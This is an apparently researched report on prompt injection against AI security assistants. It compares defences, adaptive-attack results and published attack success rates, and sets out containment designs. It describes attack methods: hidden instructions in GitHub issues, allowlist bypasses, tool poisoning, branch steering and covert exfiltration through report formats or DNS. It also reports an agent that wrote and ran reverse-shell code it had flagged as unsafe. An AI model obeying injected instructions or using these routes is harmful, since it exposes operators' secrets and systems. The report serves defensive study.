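PromptGuard stopped every injection that told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but 31.2 per cent of attacks that used knowledge of the agent's tools succeeded. In the runs where PromptGuard stopped every attack, the agent completed only 19.5 per cent of users' tasks, compared with 46.0 per cent with no defence, because the software discarded the whole document or message along with the planted sentence.

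Discarding flagged text is especially dangerous when an assistant reads logs. An intruder could add a well-known injection phrase to a malicious request so that the classifier flags the log entry and the assistant never sees evidence of the break-in. The team can send flagged entries to a person instead, but security logs and bug reports contain many real attack strings, so that person may have to read much of what the assistant was meant to read.

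Developers also restrict what users can ask for. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the general version has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain cybersecurity tasks. These safeguards are meant to stop misuse rather than injection, but they may also block authorised testers.

### Checking proposed actions

The last chance to stop an attack is after the model requests an action and before the software performs it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden. If the agent still requests the same action, the outside text probably caused the request, so MELON blocks it. CaMeL goes further by having one model plan the work from the user's request alone, while another model, which has no tools, reads the outside text.

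MELON and CaMeL both blocked most attacks in tests by He and colleagues, but they also blocked legitimate actions that depended on what the agent had just read. This is a minor problem for someone paying a known bill, but a penetration tester's next step nearly always depends on the last response. In that work, MELON would probably raise many false alarms, and CaMeL's advance plan would rarely stay usable for long.

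Harmful actions are also difficult to recognise by their appearance. Opening a remote shell may be the goal of a penetration test or, as in the attack on CAI, a sign that the target is taking over the tester. A check for suspicious commands alone can't distinguish between the two.

Simpler checks ask a person for approval or compare commands with a list. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe how both failed in a commercial product. The IBM researchers tested two proprietary agent systems in 2025, including an assistant that diagnosed GitHub issues developers had tagged for it and proposed fixes.

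An attacker could put instructions in an issue, inside a link with no visible text. GitHub displayed a blank space, but the assistant received the instructions. The assistant's developers had reasoned that a user who tags an issue is "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent", but the user couldn't see these instructions when applying the tag.

The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, and the developers had banned the options they considered dangerous. Two approved programs, one for searching files and one for editing text, had lesser-known features that run other commands. The developers had blocked one of these features but missed others. A command that matched the approved list also skipped the check for forbidden commands, so an attacker could attach a forbidden command to a permitted one. The testers gained a remote shell that could reach stored copies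 of other customers' code.

The testers could sometimes manipulate the assistant without using a forbidden command. When an issue contained a false error report that contradicted the code, the assistant often accepted the report. The testers could then get it to change its own copy of the code to match the report, which influenced the fix it proposed.

The other product let customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would open a remote shell, the model identified the code as possibly unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Better training might have prevented this, but it would not have stopped customers from running code through a debugging page that bypassed the model.

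*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) compares seven development tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools. It focuses on tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in the description a model uses to learn what a tool does. Its ratings are based on published reports of flaws and defences.

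| Tool | Risk |
|---|---|
| Claude Desktop, Claude Code | Low to medium |
| Gemini CLI | Medium |
| Langflow | Low to high |
| Cursor, Continue | Medium to high |
| Cline | High |

The researchers' own experiments also found large differences between assistants. Claude Desktop had strong guardrails, while Cursor was highly susceptible to attacks that used hidden parameters or made one tool misuse another.

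These ratings apply better to tools supervised by a developer than to automated reviewers. A tool could earn a low risk rating partly by asking for approval before it ran commands, although Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who see many such requests start to approve them without reading. Claude Code did well because its user can see each command. A month later, Guan disclosed how to steal keys from Anthropic's automated code reviewer, which runs on GitHub without anyone watching the individual commands.

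### Why fixed attack lists overstate protection

A fixed test uses attacks written before the test began, so the defence's developers may have seen those attacks, or similar ones, and adjusted the defence to stop them. CAI's guardrails are an extreme example, because the 140 attempts they blocked were repeats of attacks that their own developers had written. A real attacker can study the defence before writing the attack.

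*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks broke most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time, although the developers of most had reported attack success rates near zero.

He and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026 with two automated attackers. Each used a model to rewrite the planted text after every failure and had about 250 tries per task. The table shows the share of 40 AgentDojo tasks in which an attack eventually succeeded.

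| Model and defence | Tree search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B, no added defence | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B with Meta-SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B with PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, no added defence | 40% | 70% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with SecOPD | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, no added defence | 50% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B with PIPETTE | 5% | 10% |

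In earlier studies, the training methods Meta-SecAlign and SecOPD had achieved near-zero success rates for fixed attacks. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank instructions by source, but genetic search still hijacked it in 37 of the 40 tasks.

PIPETTE's results are impressive but probably overstate how well it would resist a skilled attacker. The model that rewrote the attacks had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE. The sample is also small, so even zero successful attacks in 40 tasks is compatible with a true success rate of about 7 per cent, by the same calculation used for CAI's guardrails.

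According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company's latest models have also saturated the commonly used fixed robustness tests, scoring so well that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. The security company PromptArmor describes its *FrontierBreach* benchmark as the only known one on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in making that claim, but if the claim is true, a team that had looked only at other benchmarks would have concluded that the model was immune.

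### When a larger set of attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers often harden a model by running an automated attacker against it, collecting every attack that works, and training the model on the collection. In November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that more successful attacks did not make better training material in one experiment, the first part of the PIPETTE study.

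He and colleagues ran two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection and then attacked both copies in three new ways. They repeated the experiment with Llama-8B and with the two kinds of training. The table shows how many of 40 test tasks the most successful of the three attacks hijacked. It also includes the attacks PIPETTE's own generator collected.

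| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying safe actions | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying safe actions | 6 | 8 | 2 |

The larger PISmith collection gave a weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but only one of those differences is large. The other two are differences of one or two tasks, which could easily be due to chance. Zorz also points out that the researchers chose these 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the results reflect known weak spots rather than typical use.

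The researchers think the generators kept finding the same few tricks. Once a generator learns to redirect an agent by claiming the user's task is finished, it gets the same reward for reusing that claim on the next task as for finding a new trick. Both generators had features to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that it could satisfy its variety features by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training a model on thousands of versions of one trick mostly teaches it to resist that trick.

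To test this explanation, He and colleagues had a model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent. Software then reduced the descriptions to a list of basic techniques, and another model scored from 0 to 1 how well the list explained attacks from a different source. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after an early point in training. PIPETTE's generator reached about 0.6. It gets an extra reward of

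$$r_{\text{cov}} = s(1-E)$$

where $s$ is 1 if the attack works and $E$ is the score for how well the techniques already found explain it. A working attack that uses a new technique therefore earns more than a reworded old one.

This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. PIPETTE's generator trained on nearly the same score that the researchers used to compare the three, which gives it an advantage. The collections also differed in size and sampling method.

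PIPETTE's collection was the largest, with 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, and it gave the best defence every time, so the experiment doesn't show that extra training attacks are harmful. When a vendor advertises that it tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, a buyer should ask how many different techniques those attacks used.

PIPETTE also trains the model to check, before each action, whether the latest outside text contains an instruction and whether the planned action serves a goal the user authorised. The second check is easy for an office assistant asked to send money to a stranger. But when a penetration tester has found a locked password file and the program that opens it, running the program does serve the user's goal, so the trap passes both checks.

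### What the makers' own figures show

Companies publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. Attack success rates from 2026 vary widely with the setting.

| Model | Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | Coding, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
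| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) | Coding, adaptive attacks, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | Instructions in outside content | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October) | Instructions in outside content | 2.87% |
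| GPT-6 Luna (October) | Instructions in outside content | 4.20% |

The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat, and Digital Applied (2026) quotes those for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic's system card. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the August result. For October, OpenAI reported that its models Sol and Luna resisted 97.13 and 95.80 per cent of attacks respectively, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November and may do better.

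Figures from different system cards are hard to compare. Opus 4.6 seems to resist injected instructions better than the newer Opus 4.8 in coding tests, probably because Anthropic's later test was harder. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna, which failed 2.94 per cent of the time, but the newer of the two Sol models did better than the older one. Either OpenAI changed the test or newer models aren't always safer.

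The OpenAI figures may also overstate its models' resistance. OpenAI uses GPT-Red, its automated attacker, both to train and to test its models, so a model may have learned to resist the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to use. TechRepublic adds that the percentages don't represent the probability of a breach in real use.

Instructions that the user types are now much less of a problem. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks, and GPT-6 Sol followed the right source in 99.99 per cent of OpenAI's tests of instruction ranking. Almost all the risk to a security assistant comes through outside content, where failure rates are far higher.

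### One attempt and a hundred attempts

At 1 per cent per attempt, a hundred independent attempts give an attacker about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, because

$$1-(1-p)^n = 1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success per attempt, $n$ is the number of attempts, and $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all of them fail.

Real attempts aren't independent, because some situations are easier to exploit than others. Suppose half of a company's assistants are immune and each attempt on the rest works 2 per cent of the time. The average is still 1 per cent per attempt, but an attacker who picks one assistant and tries 100 times succeeds only about 43 per cent of the time. If one assistant in a hundred always follows the injected instructions and the others never do, 100 attempts on the same assistant are no more likely to succeed than one.

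The results for Opus 4.6 show this effect. If attempts were independent, a 17.8 per cent success rate per attempt would have risen to 78.6 per cent after about eight tries, but the actual attacks needed 200 to reach that level. Calculating the risk of repeated attacks from a published single-attempt rate can therefore exaggerate the danger.

The GitHub assistant that Eykholt and colleagues tested posted detailed comments even when an injection failed, so an attacker could learn from each failure. They could install the assistant on their own project, refine the injected text there, and use only the finished version on the real target. The target's owner would then see only one attempt, which would probably work.

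The meaning of a published success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If 0.41 per cent of individual attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if attackers broke only 0.41 per cent of scenarios after 200 attempts at each, the model is very hard to hijack in that setting.

### When better resistance is enough

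The makers have good evidence that resistance has improved. In Anthropic's coding test, attacks succeeded against Fable 5 about a fifth as often as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with different safeguards, achieved the best result yet on a benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. Critics such as Willison and David C could accept this evidence and still object that a persistent attacker needs only one success, so no success rate above zero is good enough.

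Which argument is right depends on how easily the attacker can repeat an attempt. If independent attempts work 4 per cent of the time, an attacker needs 17 of them for an even chance of success. At 0.4 per cent, the attacker needs 173. Needing that many is an obstacle if every failure alerts the defender or requires a new account, but it hardly matters if a program can post 173 product reviews overnight.

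The makers' argument holds for an assistant that summarises public articles about new security flaws. Most injections on the open web don't target a particular assistant, the people who plant them rarely see the result, and a person can correct a bad summary. In this case, reducing the failure rate by 90% prevents about 90% of the harm.

The critics' argument applies to an AI code reviewer that holds access keys and replies to strangers in public, a scanner logged in as an administrator, or an AI penetration tester working on a hostile server. An attacker can often practice on the same product first, and one success may be enough to steal a key or take over a machine. For such work, a team should choose the most resistant model it can, then set the model's permissions on the assumption that an attacker will eventually control it.

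## What design limits the damage when an assistant is hijacked?

Pasquini and colleagues designed an architecture for AI penetration testers that assumes the model will behave arbitrarily and maliciously. It is meant to protect the operator even after hostile code takes over the worker, the part that runs commands. Other designs, such as Google DeepMind's CaMeL, are meant to keep untrusted text from influencing the assistant's decisions in the first place.

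### A worker the operator can afford to lose

Pasquini and colleagues propose an architecture in which the worker runs in its own container and holds no secrets. The orchestrator keeps the API keys, the memory and the records of earlier tests. If a tool in the worker needs a key, for example to query a paid vulnerability database, its request goes through the orchestrator, which adds the key. An attacker who controls the worker can misuse that tool during the test but can't steal the key.

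The worker and the orchestrator are on separate networks and share no folders. Two channels connect them. One carries commands to the worker and returns their output, and the other copies individual files into an isolated folder, where software or a person can inspect them. An attacker could have altered one of these files, such as a script that demonstrates a flaw, and the operator may later open it on their own computer.

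The orchestrator still has to treat everything from the worker as hostile. Suppose it has a tool that saves the final report under a name the model chooses. If the software doesn't check the name, a hijacked model could choose a path outside the reports folder and overwrite one of the orchestrator's startup files. The orchestrator should therefore run as few tools as possible.

All of the worker's traffic goes through a proxy that blocks addresses outside the agreed scope, a restriction called egress control. The orchestrator stores the list of allowed addresses, and only the user can change it. The audited tools checked only the model's proposed actions, but the proxy also blocks out-of-scope requests from hostile code that bypasses the model.

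Some tools need extra privileges, such as a port scanner, which finds out what services a machine offers. Pasquini and colleagues use a separate container for these tools that accepts only a few common settings. They leave out the option that makes the scanner run scripts, because a hijacked model could use it to run its own code with the extra privileges.

The table matches these measures to the steps of a compromise.

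| What the attacker tries to do | What stops or limits it |
|---|---|
| Run code in the worker | Nothing; the design assumes this will happen |
| Steal keys and records of earlier tests | The worker holds neither |
| Get from the worker into the orchestrator | Separate containers and networks, no shared folders, two narrow channels |
| Stay after the test | A fresh worker for each job, no access to stored program code, little memory shared between jobs |
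| Break out of the container | No Docker socket, no access to the host's network, privileged tools kept separate |
| Attack other systems from the worker | The egress proxy |

This design is proposed and has not been tested as a product, but the way Strix's sandbox protected its API key is some evidence that keeping secrets out of the worker helps.

None of these measures protects the test's findings. An attacker who controls the worker can return false output, and the final report may then describe a vulnerable server as secure.

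### Accounts for a scanner

An AI scanner needs a login to do its job, so it has to hold some secrets. PortSwigger recommends least privilege and test accounts without real administrators' permissions. A team could split the weekly scan of its online shop into three runs: one without a login, one as a customer and one as a member of staff. If a planted review hijacks the customer run, the attacker can't use the staff account.

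The staff run is safest on a test copy of the shop with invented customers. But many teams fill a test copy from the real database, which copies the planted review too. PortSwigger advises treating any text that users can modify as untrusted, even when it comes from the company's own database.

PortSwigger also recommends enforcing access rules in the application or its API instead of relying on the model to refuse. The shop's server could stop a test account from deleting any account that the test didn't create. However, the scanner is looking for mistakes in such rules, and a hijacked scanner can exploit any it finds. A separate test copy limits the damage even then.

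### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current language models, but think that agents built for one purpose can, and they describe six ways to build them. The examples in the table apply these designs to security work.

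| Pattern | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Turn an analyst's question into one of 20 stored log searches and show the results directly |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Fetch last night's alerts, summarise them and send the summary to the analyst on duty |
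| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns only a restricted answer | Label each bug report by type, without letting one report affect another |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another with no tools reads the outside text | Extract a version number from an advisory without showing the advisory to the planning model |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program for the task before any outside text arrives | CaMeL |
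| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's question before the model writes its answer | Turn a question into a document search, then summarise the results without the question |

These patterns limit what an attacker can do but don't guarantee a correct answer. With a fixed plan, text in an alert can't add a recipient, but it can still change the summary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious file can get the wrong label in the map-reduce design. They accept this in their invoice-sorting example because an attacker could get the same result by submitting a real invoice, but a false "harmless" label on a security alert is more serious.

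The patterns can also remove information that the assistant needs. In the safest design proposed for a coding agent, a separate model converts outside documentation into a strict description of a library's functions, which might, for example, limit names to 30 characters. This conversion will probably remove any injected instruction, but it also removes the explanations and code examples that would help the agent use the library.

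### Applying the Rule of Two

Meta's Rule of Two requires a team to remove an unsupervised agent's untrusted input, its sensitive access, or its ability to change or send anything. For security assistants, the choice might look like this.

| Assistant | Property to remove | How |
|---|---|---|
| Log reader | Changing or sending anything | Show the summary only to the analyst, with links and outside images disabled |
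| AI scanner | Sensitive access | Use a test copy with invented data, outside the internal network |
| Repair agent with access to production systems | Untrusted text | Accept only tickets and code written by staff |

Meta gives an example similar to the last row, a coding agent that filters its sources by author. This filter works only if it covers everything the agent reads. A colleague's ticket may include an error message containing a visitor's text, which then reaches the agent under the colleague's name.

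An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet without access to internal systems, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it gains that access. A security assistant could use this design to read public write-ups about a new flaw and then check the company's own servers. A false write-up could still mislead it about which servers are vulnerable.

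### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines a fixed plan with labels that record where each piece of data came from. An analyst might ask an assistant to look up the billing portal's owner in the ticket system and email that person last night's alerts.

1. A planning model, which sees only the analyst's request and descriptions of the tools, writes a short program. The program searches the tickets, extracts the owner's address, fetches the alerts and sends the email.
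2. Ordinary software, the interpreter, runs the program. The search returns a ticket to which an attacker has added text.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the ticket and extracts an address. The planted text may make it return the attacker's address.
4. The interpreter stores the address with labels for its source and for who may read it. Before it sends the email, a policy checks these labels. It can block the email because the recipient's address came from an untrusted ticket.

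The planted text can't add a step, such as deleting the logs, because the planning model wrote the program before the assistant read the ticket. The labels are still necessary because a correct plan can use false data. But if the owner's real address comes from the ticket, it gets the same label as a planted one, so the policy also blocks the legitimate email.

Tallam and Miller (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025) attribute many of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to this strictness. They suggest requiring only a basic check for low-risk actions, such as reading a calendar. Changes within the user's own environment would need confirmation, and irreversible or external actions would still go through the full checks. The email to the portal's owner would still need approval under this scheme.

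### How well CaMeL works

CaMeL blocks almost all attacks in published tests, but estimates of how much it reduces task performance vary widely. A study by He and colleagues found only a small loss on ordinary tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a competing defence and compares it with CaMeL on AgentDojo. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests systems in which several agents work together.

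| Source | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tallam and Miller, citing an earlier result | Not given | 67% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (29.9%) |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | 0.2%, against 12.9% without it | 21.6 percentage points fewer than without it, on a separate benchmark |

Some of the variation may come from how thoroughly the researchers described the tools. An ordinary agent can work out a tool's output format by calling the tool and looking at the result, but CaMeL's planning model has to write code that handles the result before it has seen one. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output to get reasonable performance. Better models also help, since the loss was only 13.4 points for the two strongest models they tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

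The fall from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent is weaker evidence for CaMeL than it appears, because two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of it. The attacks never worked on GPT-5.5, even without CaMeL. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it, because rewording the planted text doesn't help an attacker add a step to a program that the planning model has already written.

### When a fixed plan isn't enough

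This protection can fail when one agent gives another a task. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill et al., a coordinating agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. An attacker had put an instruction in the database. The coordinating agent's program pasted the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent's plan then included an extra email sending the applicants' details to an outside address.

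All three agents used CaMeL, and each followed its own plan correctly. Many AI penetration testers also divide the work between agents, so they could have the same weakness. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this weakness by splitting each request into an instruction, which the next agent's planning model can read, and data, which it can't. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. None of the attacks in their benchmark succeeded against this version.

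An attacker can also influence which part of a plan the agent follows. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, January 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that work by looking at a screen and clicking, as some scanners do. The planning model has no access to the screen, so its program has to cover every likely situation in advance. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks. The system, CaMeL-NOVA, kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of the best ordinary agents.

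Most of these programs probably need a branch for closing cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues disguised an advertisement as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They call this branch steering. The attacker gets the agent to use an existing step in the wrong place, without adding a new one.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (October 2026) reported in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that these attacks succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time against CaMeL-NOVA, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5 per cent). Their own system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch before the agent starts. A proxy then checks where each web request is going, so closing a cookie notice could no longer take the agent to an unapproved site. If the proxy has a description of the site, it also checks which operation the request performs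 and what values it contains.

COBRA stopped every attack in the researchers' own benchmark and kept 97 per cent of the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. It also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four other benchmarks, which is better evidence because other researchers designed those attacks. But COBRA doesn't establish whether what the agent sees is true, so a false statement that a page has no forms could still make a scanner take the branch that skips the page.

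Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, check the whole plan before the agent runs any of it. One of their examples comes from a security operations centre, where the incident response team must approve the isolation of any machine from the network:

$$\text{Always}(\text{isolated} \Rightarrow \text{approved})$$

One example is a rule that the plan must never isolate a machine without the team's approval. CaMeL checks a rule only when the agent is about to act, so a long investigation could end with a blocked action. CaMeLoT checks every path through the program before it runs. If a path leads to isolation without approval, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The check is conservative about loops and may reject some safe plans. It can catch a bad plan early, but it can't detect a false alert that leads a good plan to the wrong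 conclusion.

### Splitting a code reviewer in two

An AI reviewer for a public project often breaks the Rule of Two. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions workflow runs in the same trust domain by default, so a hijacked agent can access authentication secrets and contact any address.

Suppose the online shop's developers replace such a reviewer with two separate jobs, a reader and a publisher. The reader uses the model to examine the pull request. The publisher is a short, ordinary program that turns the reader's report into a comment.

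| | Original reviewer | Reader | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a language model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input | The whole pull request | The whole pull request | A report in a fixed format |
| Secrets | API key and GitHub token | None | GitHub token |
| Can change the project | Yes | No | Can comment, but can't change code |
| Can contact | Any address | The model, through a proxy | GitHub |

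The reader needs an API key to use the model, which the developers keep in a proxy outside the reader's container. An attacker who hijacks the reader could still run up a bill through the proxy, which is a reason to set a spending limit.

The developers also have to prevent strangers from replacing the reader. Under GitHub's `pull_request` trigger, a stranger could edit the workflow file to skip the review and forge the report. The reader should therefore run from the project's own workflow file, with a read-only token and no secrets, and receive the proposed changes as text.

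In June, GitHub (2026) announced that version 7 of its standard component for copying code refuses by default to fetch code from a fork into the workflows that usually have access to secrets. This makes it harder for a stranger's configuration file to reach the agent. It wouldn't have stopped Guan's attack on Anthropic's reviewer, because the planted text was in the pull request's title.

The report can contain at most ten findings. Each one has only three fields:

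- the number of a changed line, up to 1,024
- a type of flaw, from a list of 32
- a severity, from four levels

The publisher rejects anything else and writes the comment from its own stock sentences. If planted text tells the reader to publish its environment variables as a "security finding", the reader has no field to put them in.

A fixed format can still carry hidden data. Each finding has 1,024 × 32 × 4 possible values, which is 17 bits of information, so one report can carry

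$$10 \times (\log_2 1024 + \log_2 32 + \log_2 4) = 170 \text{ bits}$$

An access key of 40 random characters from a set of 64 contains 240 bits. If the reader had such a key, an attacker could extract it in two reports that look like ordinary lists of flaws. The report format therefore doesn't remove the need to keep secrets away from the reader.

GitHub sells a similar design as GitHub Agentic Workflows. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the agent runs with read-only permissions and requests actions in a structured format, and separate jobs carry them out. Before those jobs run, another job looks for leaked secrets and malicious changes, according to GitHub's description of the architecture. The format is much less strict than in the example above, because the agent can write comments and propose code. A project can also configure some requests to merge code automatically, which would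 restore much of the power that the separation took from a hijacked agent.

These workflows don't run on pull requests from forks by default, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. This is sensible, but it excludes most contributions from strangers. A project that wants an AI review of those contributions has to allow forks explicitly and then depends on the separation.

### A false verdict in a valid report

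Suppose a stranger's pull request removes the check that stops one customer from reading another customer's orders. In a code comment, the stranger claims that the company's gateway, which handles requests before they reach the shop, now performs this check. The reader has no access to the gateway's settings. If it relies on the comment, it returns a report with no findings.

The publisher accepts the report because an empty list is valid, and posts a comment that the automated review found no problems. Both jobs have worked as designed and no key has leaked. But if a maintainer relies on the comment and merges the change, it will still expose customers' addresses.

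Software can check a report's format, but a false verdict can have the same format as a true one. The developers can reduce the effect of a false verdict by denying the publisher permission to approve or merge changes. They could also have the publisher list any changed access checks, using a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the model. A maintainer would then see that a check had been removed even if the reader reported no problems.

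Reading each file in a separate model call, as in the map-reduce pattern, would stop a distraction in one file from hiding a flaw in another, but the model would miss flaws that are visible only when comparing several files. Removing free text also means that maintainers no longer get an explanation of each finding or a suggested fix, so they may take longer to work out whether the finding is real.

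### Penetration testers have to change their plans

A fixed plan suits a nightly alert summary much better than a penetration test, because, as Rahul Dev T Y and Nath observe, AI penetration testers adapt their strategy to what they find. Much of a test's value comes from finding something nobody expected.

AWS tells Security Agent customers that they can't see in advance what a test will do, because the plan changes as the agent explores the application. They can follow the logs and stop the test if it goes wrong.

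A team can still use fixed plans for the routine parts of a test, such as checking every page for missing security headers. For the rest, the agent has to react to the target, so the team must rely on containment. This makes the separate worker and the egress proxy more important for a penetration testing assistant than for almost any other kind.

### Logins that leave the approved network

An egress list that contains only the shop's own addresses breaks single sign-on, because the login happens at an outside provider. Adding the provider to the list solves this for an application the company knows well. The network block in AWS's service allows "accessible" addresses as well as the test's targets, and a login provider seems to fit there.

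The allowlist should be as narrow as possible. If the login provider also hosts public pages or files on the same domain, allowing the whole domain gives an attacker a place to send stolen data. COBRA's proxy could address this by restricting requests to particular operations on a site. A proxy has to decrypt the traffic to do this, and someone has to keep the description of the site up to date.

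The orchestrator could also handle the login itself and give the worker only the resulting session. An attacker who controlled the worker could misuse that session until it expired but would never get the password. This works only for providers the company already knows.

### Data can leave through permitted channels

A network restriction may also have gaps that the team doesn't know about. AWS advertised one mode of its code-running service for AI agents as completely isolated from outside networks. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) revealed in March that the sandbox still allowed DNS lookups, which could carry commands in and data out. AWS had initially decided to change only the documentation, but it closed this route in April. A team should therefore test its sandbox by trying to send harmless data out, instead of relying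 on the name of a setting.

Some outbound connections have to stay open, such as a scanner's requests to the shop it is testing. Tallam and Miller point out that a program can leak a secret number just by repeating a harmless request that many times. Rate limits slow such leaks but rarely stop them completely.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) measured what harm an attacker can still do when software outside the model restricts its actions. The researchers simulated a fully compromised model by inserting the attacker's tool calls directly, so the result didn't depend on whether a particular text would hijack the model. In 14 of the failures they list (78 per cent), the harmful action was of a type that the legitimate task also needed. An agent that has to change scheduled payments, for example, can change the wrong one. Tighter rules about amounts and recipients could stop some of these attacks, but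 a penetration tester often can't specify the correct values before the test.

Attacks through memory are also hard to block. An agent that remembers earlier tests can work faster, but text from one hostile server may influence its next job even after the operator has replaced the worker. Pasquini and colleagues know of no reliable automatic way to tell harmful memories from useful ones, and there are too many for a person to approve each one. They recommend sharing as little memory as possible between jobs. A consultancy that starts each job with an empty memory also keeps one client's secrets out of the next client's test.

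## How should a team test, run and supervise such an assistant?

Suppose the online shop's developers want an assistant to test the shop's staging copy, where they privately try out changes, before each weekly release. The assistant reads support tickets to learn about customer complaints and source code to find likely weak points, then tests those points on the staging copy. The developers have separated the worker from the orchestrator and put an egress proxy in front of the worker, but they still have to decide what the assistant may read, how to test it and who checks its results.

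### The online shop, source by source

The table lists each source of text, the people who can write to it and the worst action that could follow.

| What the assistant reads | Who can write to it | Worst action that could follow | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and profiles on the staging copy | Any customer, if the team copies them from the live shop | It uses its staff login to change accounts or publish what it has found | Invented data, on a copy the public can't reach |
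| Support tickets | Anyone who can email the shop | It enters its password on a fake login page | The orchestrator handles logins, and only with the shop's own provider |
| Staff tickets | Employees, who often paste in customers' messages | The same | The same |
| The shop's source code | Developers and outside contributors | It believes a comment about a check that doesn't exist and skips a serious flaw | Read-only access, and a test of every such claim on the staging copy |
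| Code libraries from outside | Their maintainers, or anyone who takes over a maintainer's account | It runs a hostile script | A disposable worker with no secrets |
| Configuration files and skills | Anyone whose version the software loads | It follows an attacker's instructions as if they came from the team | Only versions that a developer has reviewed |
| Files and responses from the staging server | Anyone who can upload a file or has broken in | A hostile program takes over the worker and attacks other systems | A disposable worker and the egress proxy |
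| Notes from earlier runs | Indirectly, everyone above | An old attack affects a new test | Empty memory at the start of each run |

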